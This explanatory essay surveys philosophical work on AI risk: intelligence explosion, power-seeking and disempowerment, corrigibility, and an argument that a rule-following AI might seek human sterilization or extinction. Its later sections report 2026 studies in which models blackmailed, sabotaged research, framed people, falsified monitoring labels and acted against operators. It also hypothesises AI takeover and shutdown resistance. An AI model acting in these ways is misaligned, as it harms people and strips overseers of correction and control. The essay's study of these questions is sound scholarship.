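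Bostrom's version of the argument helps show which of these to expect. The speed of progress depends on optimization power, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving AI, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom thinks that once AI systems do most of the research, optimization power will rise in proportion to their capability. If he is right, and recalcitrance stays constant, each doubling of capability (one generation) takes equally long. If recalcitrance instead halves with each doubling, every generation takes half as long as the last, which gives the four-year series. So proportionality alone doesn't make progress finish in a fixed time, though regular doubling would also be alarming if it happened every month.

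Thorstad objects that Chalmers gives too little reason to believe the proportionality thesis, and that Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to stay low either are unconvincing or do not support an explosion. Bostrom had suggested, for instance, that if algorithms became hard to improve, developers could still add hardware and data. Thorstad and others also argued from past trends that AI progress would level off in the near future, but it had not done so by late 2026. The mathematical results from that autumn, described above, would have been far beyond the models of 2022. Rapid progress need not feed on itself, however, and the objection about proportionality does not depend on a slowdown having started.

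Bales and colleagues add a mathematical objection. Saying that design capacity C is proportional to intelligence I means that C = a × I for some positive constant a. This makes sense only if amounts of intelligence can be multiplied, and they may not be. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, ranks talc at 1 and diamond at 10, but this doesn't mean that diamond is ten times as hard, because the scale only puts minerals in order. If intelligence is like this, the proportionality thesis can't be stated meaningfully.

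This is a good objection to the thesis as Chalmers words it, but it may not be such a problem for the underlying worry. One could define a generation by a list of tasks that AI must be able to do, and then time how long each generation takes, without needing a scale of intelligence.

Bales and colleagues share Thorstad's wish for more evidence but find the thesis "less outlandish than it may at first seem". It could hold even if a 10 percent gain in one system's intelligence helped only indirectly, by giving human engineers ideas for another system, and took years of trial and error to produce results. It also only has to hold until AI is far beyond human level. This defense makes the thesis easier to believe, but if every gain takes years to produce results, progress might be steady without ever being rapid, and Chalmers's argument needs each stage to follow soon after the last.

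People might also decide to stop AI development, but Bales and colleagues doubt that this would work for long, because companies and armed forces have strong incentives to continue and no global body can enforce a ban. People would also have to keep track of what automated AI researchers were doing, but *Comprehension Audits* reports no known work on scaling human oversight to the huge volume of code and experiments they produce.

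Bales and colleagues conclude that the questions about power-seeking and rapid progress are both "unsettled". Speaking for himself in his interview with Rutgers University–Newark, Kirk-Giannini said he thinks society should approach AI with a "safety mindset", as it does nuclear technology and research on deadly pathogens, assuming that it will cause serious harm unless people take precautions. On this view, extreme caution makes sense even if the risk is not very high, partly because caution keeps it low. He added that people should worry just as much about AI-driven misinformation.

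### Where philosophers might help

The companion survey, *Artificial Intelligence: Approaches to Safety* (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2025), reviews research on reducing the harms of AI. It focuses on areas where philosophers have contributed most or are in a position to contribute. The areas they name are ethical AI, scalable oversight, interpretability and corrigibility. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the boundaries of the field. They argue that the obvious definition, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, is in tension with how people in the field think and talk.

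Ethical AI is the attempt to give AI systems human goals, values and ethical principles. Someone has to choose the principles, and moral philosophers have long disagreed about which to choose. Even a system that followed the chosen principles might not be safe, and D'Alessandro doubts that it would be if they came from some popular moral theories.

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems even when they are much more capable than the people who made them. This is hard for the same reason that a patient can't easily check a surgeon's work. The supervisor needs a sign of good work that they can recognize without the expert's skill, but a system might learn to produce that sign without doing good work. Researchers have made progress in limited settings, but according to *Comprehension Audits*, as of October 2026 there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in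 production.

Interpretability researchers try to make complex models understandable, so they need an account of what understanding a model involves. A complete list of a model's calculations would be accurate but would not help anyone understand it. D'Alessandro's work on explanatory proofs deals with a similar problem in mathematics.

Corrigibility researchers aim to ensure that powerful AI systems will not resist being shut down or modified. If the Instrumental Convergence Thesis is right, most goals give a system some reason to resist, because it cannot achieve them once it is off. Rewarding the system for being shut down might only give it a reason to provoke a shutdown. The difficulty is to describe an agent that pursues its goals competently but does not care whether people stop it.

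### Domination without harm

These lines of research are meant to keep people safe and in control. Many people who write about AI risk treat the loss of control as a disaster in itself, and D'Alessandro examines one reason for thinking so in "Artificial Power, Domination and Control of Humanity's Future", forthcoming in the *Philosophical Quarterly*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, some writers rank "losing control of our future" as a catastrophe on par with human extinction. It is easy to see why extinction would be terrible, but less clear why losing control would be as bad if people went on living good lives. A natural answer is that AI systems would then dominate them.

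The idea comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. Its best-known recent defender is Philip Pettit. Republicans say that a slave is unfree even if a kind master always lets him do as he likes, because the master could interfere at any moment and nobody could stop him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes domination as a kind of unjust, unchecked power that lets its holder define other people or set the terms on which they act.

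Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a superintelligent AI would make people its slaves even if it wished them well, because it could interfere in their choices without regard to their interests. He writes that "benevolence is not enough" and compares people in this position to pets, which are still pets even if their owners are kind. If Sparrow is right, even complete success in giving AI good goals would not prevent this disaster.

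D'Alessandro disputes the claim that domination by AI must lead to disaster, and he gave a public lecture on this theme at Virginia Commonwealth University in April 2025. According to the VCU Philosophy Department's announcement, *Spring 2025 Philosophy and Public Affairs Lecture* (2025), some philosophers hold that such domination is always bad because of the characteristic harms it causes, and D'Alessandro's thesis was that powerful AI might dominate humans without causing these harms.

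People at the mercy of a boss or a husband often live anxiously, flatter him and keep their opinions to themselves. Perhaps people would do none of this under an AI system that reliably left them alone. If so, and if domination is bad because of what it does to people, domination by AI might not be so bad. But giving up control would not be safe without good evidence that the system would go on leaving people alone, and the argument from power-seeking is a reason to doubt that they would have it.

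A republican can also reply that the relationship itself is bad, whatever its effects. Sparrow's remark about pets suggests this view. D'Alessandro's thesis does not refute the view, but it makes the comparison with extinction harder to defend. Most people would accept that being a well-kept pet is somewhat degrading, but would find it much harder to believe that it is as bad as human extinction.

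In a paper that was also forthcoming in the *Philosophical Quarterly* when he posted it, Bales mostly sets aside how bad it would be for humans to lose power and asks whether they would lose it if AI systems gained a great deal. The argument that AI systems would seek power is about power to do things, such as money and technology. One party can gain that kind of power without anyone else losing anything, whereas a gain in power over others is a loss for them. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich and leaves other people better off too.

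Bales separates three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people, incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilization. He agrees with Sparrow that domination in the republican sense, which requires only having such power and not using it, would be likely if AI systems became powerful enough. Whether they would actively use this power is much less certain. They would have to be strong enough to control people but still weak enough to benefit from human labor or be threatened by human resistance. Even then, trade might serve them better than force, as it often does for countries.

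AI systems are most likely to incapacitate and disenfranchise humans on a large scale if their goals span long times and vast distances, so that they always seek more resources. Bales considers the existing arguments for such strong assumptions speculative, and his view of AI takeover is more skeptical than the one in the joint survey.

In one of his examples, which bears directly on D'Alessandro's topic, humans keep Earth and flourish on it while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide what happens there. Humanity would have lost control of most of the future, but it might have weapons good enough to deter the AI systems from interfering on Earth. In that case there would be little or no domination, so someone who thinks the loss of control is terrible would need a reason other than domination.

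People might also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes an argument that societies have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed people, and AI could end that need. If so, people might gradually lose their influence over companies and governments, and it would be hard to say who, if anyone, was dominating them.

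## Why an AI that follows moral rules might still be unsafe

Giving AI systems good morals might be one way to prevent AI catastrophes. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that this would protect people less than many have hoped. He wrote most of the paper during his CAIS fellowship, and *Philosophical Studies* published it online in 2024 and in print in 2025.

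D'Alessandro concentrates on deontology, which does not judge acts mainly by their consequences, because it seems the most promising kind of morality for making AI safe. It is perhaps the most popular view among professional ethicists, logicians have already formalized reasoning about duties, and many versions include strong rules against causing harm. Consequentialism, by contrast, recommends whatever has the best expected results, even if that means sacrificing people. He says little about virtue ethics because it has no widely accepted formulation that makes clear predictions about safety.

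### Being moral and being safe

D'Alessandro sets three minimum conditions for calling an AI morally aligned. It must have rules it can use to evaluate almost any action in almost any situation, quickly and accurately enough to be useful (applicability). The rules must largely guide what it does (guidance), so an AI that gave moral permissibility a weight of 0.2 and efficient use of resources 0.8 would not qualify. And the rules must reasonably count as moral (morality), for instance by coming from a plausible moral theory or matching common moral judgments. An AI that did whatever produced the most paperclips would not be morally aligned, even if its rules were clear and it followed them faithfully.

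D'Alessandro defines an AI as safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans. He doesn't specify how much harm is undue. He considers only extreme harms like extinction, since anyone would call an AI unsafe if it had a real chance of causing them.

An AI can be safe or moral without being both. A dishonest, abusive chatbot behaves badly but endangers nobody if it can talk only to a few researchers who know not to take its insults seriously. A consequentialist AI might follow its moral theory perfectly and still be unsafe, because it might sacrifice many human test subjects if it expected the results to be worth it.

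An AI that follows plausible moral rules could still do unjustified harm, because those rules might be false. This is a reply to the objection that any harm done by a truly moral AI is justified, so nobody should call it unsafe. Even if developers picked the true rules, they could not be sure they had. They would have to be confident that the rules were correct, that training had instilled them, that the AI could apply them to real cases, and that its shortcuts were accurate when it could not. If each of these independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance of all four would be about 66 percent. So if such an AI threatened to end humanity, people would have at least as much reason to doubt its morals as their own.

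When morality and safety conflict, D'Alessandro would put safety first, for four reasons. Safety measures can usually be reversed, unlike extinction. What is morally best may not be best all things considered, since people also have nonmoral reasons to want humanity to continue, such as finishing their long-term projects. There may be no moral truths, in which case moral rules would presumably be too weak to outweigh people's interest in surviving. And people may owe some loyalty to their own species. He takes this last idea from Bernard Williams, who imagined wise and benevolent aliens concluding that things would never improve in this part of the universe until humans were gone. Williams thought people would be right to resist.

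The point about reversibility is the strongest because it needs no controversial philosophy. Someone unsure of an AI's morals can restrain it now and change their mind later. D'Alessandro gives safety priority only when the risk of catastrophe is great enough. An AI that killed five people to perfect a hugely beneficial technology would be unsafe by many reasonable standards, but he doesn't conclude that nobody should build it.

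### From avoiding harm to having no children

Strict deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are always wrong, even to save a million others. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. A popular alternative is moderate deontology, which relies on the harm-benefit asymmetry, the principle that the reasons against causing a harm are much, but not infinitely, stronger than the reasons for giving a corresponding benefit. On this view, it may be acceptable to kill one person to save a million, but it is wrong to kill one to save one other.

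This sounds innocuous, but D'Alessandro shows how it can lead to anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence:

1. Procreation causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. By the harm-benefit asymmetry, a harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
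4. The expected benefits of procreation for the person created are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Therefore procreation is wrong.

Much depends on what "dramatically" means. Suppose a typical life contains three units of good for every unit of bad. Creating such a life is permissible if benefits need only be twice as great as harms, but not if they must be ten times as great.

David Benatar, the best-known anti-natalist, argued that most lives are very bad. The argument above requires only the weaker claim that the good in a typical life doesn't vastly outweigh the bad. Benatar also has a "misanthropic" argument, based on the suffering a new person is likely to cause others.

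Mogensen and MacAskill's paralysis argument goes further. Driving to the shops delays other drivers a little, which can change when couples conceive and therefore which children are born. The driver has then partly caused everything those children and their descendants suffer. The benefits are also large, but probably not vastly larger than the harms, so the asymmetry forbids the trip. People will also suffer if the driver stays home, but then the driver only allows the suffering, and most deontologists think allowing harm is less serious than causing it. It seems to follow that everyone should do as little as possible.

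D'Alessandro thinks the philosopher Charlotte Unruh has answered this argument. She holds that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act does not raise anyone's risk of harm beforehand, and a trip to the shops makes no particular person's prospects worse. Whether her answer also defeats anti-natalism is less clear, because philosophers disagree about whether creating someone counts as raising that person's risk.

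### Why the AI might not keep to itself

An AI that thought procreation wrong might simply refuse to help with it, or shut itself down. D'Alessandro replies that people would probably replace an AI that kept refusing requests, and that developers might have made it unable to destroy itself, perhaps because earlier systems shut down too readily. The point about replacement supports him only if the AI foresees being replaced and tries to prevent it, since replacing the AI would otherwise remove the danger.

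Most deontologists also think duties are agent-relative, meaning that each person must avoid killing rather than minimize the total number of killings. On this view, it is wrong to kill one person to stop someone else from killing five. An AI with agent-relative duties presumably would not wipe out humans to stop them from having children.

An anti-natalist AI might, however, worry about its own future acts. If it expects people to use it, or a later version, to help settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds, it would regard this as an enormous wrong that it was going to commit. If its duty is to minimize the total number of wrongs it commits, its best option may be to get rid of people first, since there are about 10¹⁰ of them, against 10²³ or even 10³⁸ possible future beings. If it must do this without committing any wrongs along the way, it could not kill anyone, but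 it might judge painless mass sterilization permissible.

This assumes that the AI would take responsibility for its later versions. D'Alessandro compares the AI to a person who learns that brain surgery will turn them into a sadistic murderer and would surely feel a special duty to prevent the crimes.

In a draft of *Is Deontological AI Safe?* posted for comment in May 2023, D'Alessandro wrote that minimizing one's own future wrongs at any cost "isn't much in the spirit of mainstream deontology". He suggested that a developer might choose the rule anyway, as a safety feature. In the published paper, he instead says that the view has several prominent defenders, and cites Heuer, Otsuka and Côté. Three defenders don't make the view mainstream, but a developer who adopted it would not simply be misunderstanding deontology.

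The draft also conceded that the argument probably doesn't work against threshold deontology, on which prohibitions lapse once the consequences of obeying them are bad enough. When the stakes are that high, an AI following this view would act as a consequentialist would, with the same dangers. The published paper mentions threshold deontology but omits the concession, though the concession still seems right.

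D'Alessandro's other scenario needs fewer unusual premises. An AI that cares whether people in general behave well could try to persuade them to stop having children, and it might need to convince only a few leaders who could persuade or coerce everyone else. D'Alessandro argues that even voluntary extinction could be a catastrophe, because a choice can be voluntary in some sense and still be tragic, as when someone commits suicide under social pressure. He adds that when an AI is superhumanly convincing, honest persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation.

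Both scenarios require the AI to accept the anti-natalist conclusion. D'Alessandro agrees that most people would drop their moral theory if they discovered that it recommended extinction, but he says that nobody can rely on an AI to have the common sense, caution and sensitivity to social pressure that hold people back. When a reader of the draft raised the danger of an AI exploiting loopholes, D'Alessandro replied that the wording of the rules is only part of the problem. An AI's behavior also depends on how it interprets concepts like harm, weighs different violations and handles risk, so people should expect surprises.

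### Contracts and coin flips

Contractualists think an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Many of them also think it is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent. Nobody can consent to being born, so some philosophers have derived anti-natalism from this view too. Almost everyone would reject a principle that required extinction, but an AI that was certain of its principles might dismiss their objections as unreasonable. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns also considered what contractualists could say against extinction and found no obvious moral objection if it was voluntary.

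Non-aggregative deontologists, following John Taurek, deny that harms to different people add up, so they hold that a million deaths are no worse than one. Some would flip a fair coin to decide whether to save a few people or many, and others would weight the coin by the size of each group. D'Alessandro points out that if an AI used a weighted coin to choose between extinction and the loss of half of humanity, there would be a one-in-three chance of extinction.

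This example doesn't work as it stands. The people who die in the milder outcome also die in the worse one, so choosing the milder outcome saves half of humanity and leaves nobody worse off. Taurek's followers have no reason to flip a coin unless the two groups contain different people. A better example would be an AI that could save either eight billion humans or four billion digital minds, because the weighted coin would leave the humans with a one-in-three chance of dying. D'Alessandro's broader complaint still holds, since a theory that doesn't count deaths can't easily explain why extinction is especially bad.

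### Can better rules fix the problem?

Developers could weaken the asymmetry, for example by giving harms only twice the weight of benefits, and procreation might then be permissible. D'Alessandro objects that the more equally a theory treats harms and benefits, the more it resembles consequentialism. The objection has some force, because under a two-to-one weighting an AI could kill a person and use the organs to save three others. But a deontologist could weigh harms much more heavily than benefits when they fall on different people, and only slightly more heavily when they fall on the same person. This would protect the organ donor and still let people have children. It would not answer Benatar's misanthropic argument, which is about harm to others.

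Another option is to put strict safety rules on top of the moral ones. D'Alessandro thinks this is difficult because almost every act has some tiny chance of causing serious harm. If the rules forbid all such acts, the AI can do nothing. If they forbid only acts above some level of risk, they don't rank the acts they forbid, which matters if the AI is forced to choose between a thousand deaths and extinction. The safety rules may also contradict the moral ones, for instance if the AI believes it has a duty to promote anti-natalism and the safety rules forbid doing so.

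D'Alessandro's colleague at CAIS, Mitchell Barrington, is more hopeful. In *Absolutist AI* (2023), he argues for training AI systems never to do certain things, however much good might come of them. He reasons that if an AI's goals favor killing millions of people, those goals are far more likely to be wrong than to match what people want. A ban would also stop an AI from replacing humans with much happier beings, even if it had correctly calculated that this would increase total welfare. It would prevent a system that learns by experiment from trying something disastrous even once. An AI could also treat allowing its own shutdown as a duty, even if its goals favored staying on.

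Barrington's answer to the problem of risk is an AI that adds up the expected violations of duty for each act, rounds the total, and chooses the act with the smallest violation. If acts tie, it picks the one with the best expected consequences. Suppose each death counts as −1 and the AI rounds to the nearest tenth. A 1 percent chance of killing one person comes to −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the AI may take that risk for a good enough reason. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to −8,000, which does not round to zero. The AI would also choose a thousand deaths over extinction.

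This answers D'Alessandro's worry about ranking forbidden acts, though someone still has to decide how coarsely to round. Loopholes are a bigger problem. Barrington notes that an AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves. An AI that persuaded humanity to stop having children would not break a ban on killing either.

Carlsmith wants AI systems to reject "rogue" actions, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown, because of what those actions are. On his account, an agent with a deontological rule against lying won't lie now, even if its honesty will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. Unlike the AI that minimizes its own future wrongs, such an agent would not sterilize anyone to avoid doing wrong later.

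Carlsmith nonetheless opposes absolute prohibitions because he expects them to make an AI too cautious to be useful. He also worries that an AI with ambitious goals would find a harmful route that its rules don't cover. He thinks the standard argument for AI takeover applies even to an AI with ideal human morals, which would take over in a virtuous way. He therefore agrees with D'Alessandro that good morals aren't enough to make an AI safe, and disagrees mainly about whether something like deontology, aimed at the right actions, can provide what else is needed.

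### Ethical training in 2026

Anthropic's "constitution" describes how its Claude models should behave. The part reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) gives safety priority over ethics because the company's attempts to give Claude good enough values may fail, a reason much like D'Alessandro's. Anthropic also sets a few absolute limits for cases where the stakes are especially high, but otherwise prefers judgment to rules because rules can produce bad results in situations nobody anticipated.

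In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether ethical training improves models' behavior. They gave models fictional dilemmas in which they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

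The most efficient training material was a set of conversations, quite different from the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations cut misbehavior to about zero with one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of direct examples, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

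These results are good evidence that ethical training can improve behavior in situations unlike the training examples, but they are much less relevant to D'Alessandro's argument. Any moral theory that a developer would consider condemns blackmail in these dilemmas, so an anti-natalist AI could pass every test. Kutasov and colleagues also say that aligning superintelligent models is unsolved, and that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Their method works by teaching models to act for reasons, but D'Alessandro fears an AI that follows its reasons to a terrible conclusion.

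Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, came closer to testing whether the choice of moral theory matters. They trained copies of a small model on constitutions based on deontology, consequentialism, virtue ethics or subordination to humans. The original model gave unsafe answers more than 90 percent of the time, and all four kinds of training made it much safer. Virtue ethics did best, deontology and consequentialism were about equal, and subordination did worst. The copies trained on the three moral theories also tended to adopt their theory's distinctive beliefs, which supports D'Alessandro's assumption that an AI could learn a particular theory rather than just general good behavior. But the safety test measured only whether models refused harmful requests, and all reasonable theories tend to agree about those.

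Just telling an AI to follow a moral theory seems to do little good. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), AI agents misbehaved 70.3 percent of the time by default, 65.6 percent when told to reason as deontologists, 92.9 percent as virtue ethicists and 98.7 percent as utilitarians. These results fit D'Alessandro's view that deontology looks safer than its rivals but still isn't very safe.

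Training on a constitution can also have side effects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that gave subtly misaligned answers 15 to 40.5 percent of the time after such training, depending on how the constitution presented its rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave such answers 1 percent of the time. None of the trained models became egregiously misaligned, and the count of subtly misaligned answers includes those flagged as politically sensitive.

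In July 2026 Anthropic described leading models from several developers sabotaging code, helping with fraud, falsifying labels used for AI monitoring and coaching whistleblowers. Coaching a whistleblower may sometimes be right, so the coaching could be a small real example of a model's morals leading it to act against its operators' wishes.

### Does the doubt extend to all moral alignment?

D'Alessandro concludes that his arguments cast doubt on moral alignment in general as a way to reduce existential risk. If even the most harm-averse morality isn't safe, he suggests, the others are unlikely to do better. But the anti-natalist arguments work because deontologists are so averse to causing harm. They wouldn't apply to a theory that weighed harms and benefits equally, though such a theory might favor replacing people with happier beings. Problems with three kinds of deontology are therefore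 weak evidence about moralities with a different structure. D'Alessandro himself says that there are many plausible moral rules and that it would be surprising if all of them threatened human survival.

D'Alessandro's more general points give better reasons to doubt that moral rules would make an AI safe. Whatever the rules are, developers can't be certain that they are correct or that an AI has learned them. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) adds that if AI systems were moral agents who chose to follow moral standards, there would be no guarantee that their values would match people's. These are good reasons not to rely on moral alignment alone, but they don't show that it is useless, and D'Alessandro says that it is worth pursuing.

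The largest gap in D'Alessandro's case is that it leaves out ordinary moral judgment. An AI that learned to imitate this judgment would meet his own condition for having moral rules, and today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, are closer to doing that than to following any of the three theories. Most people reject an argument once they see that it recommends extinction, and a model might learn to do the same. It could still copy people's mistakes or judge badly in situations no human has faced, but it would take a different argument from the ones about deontology to show that this would be catastrophic.
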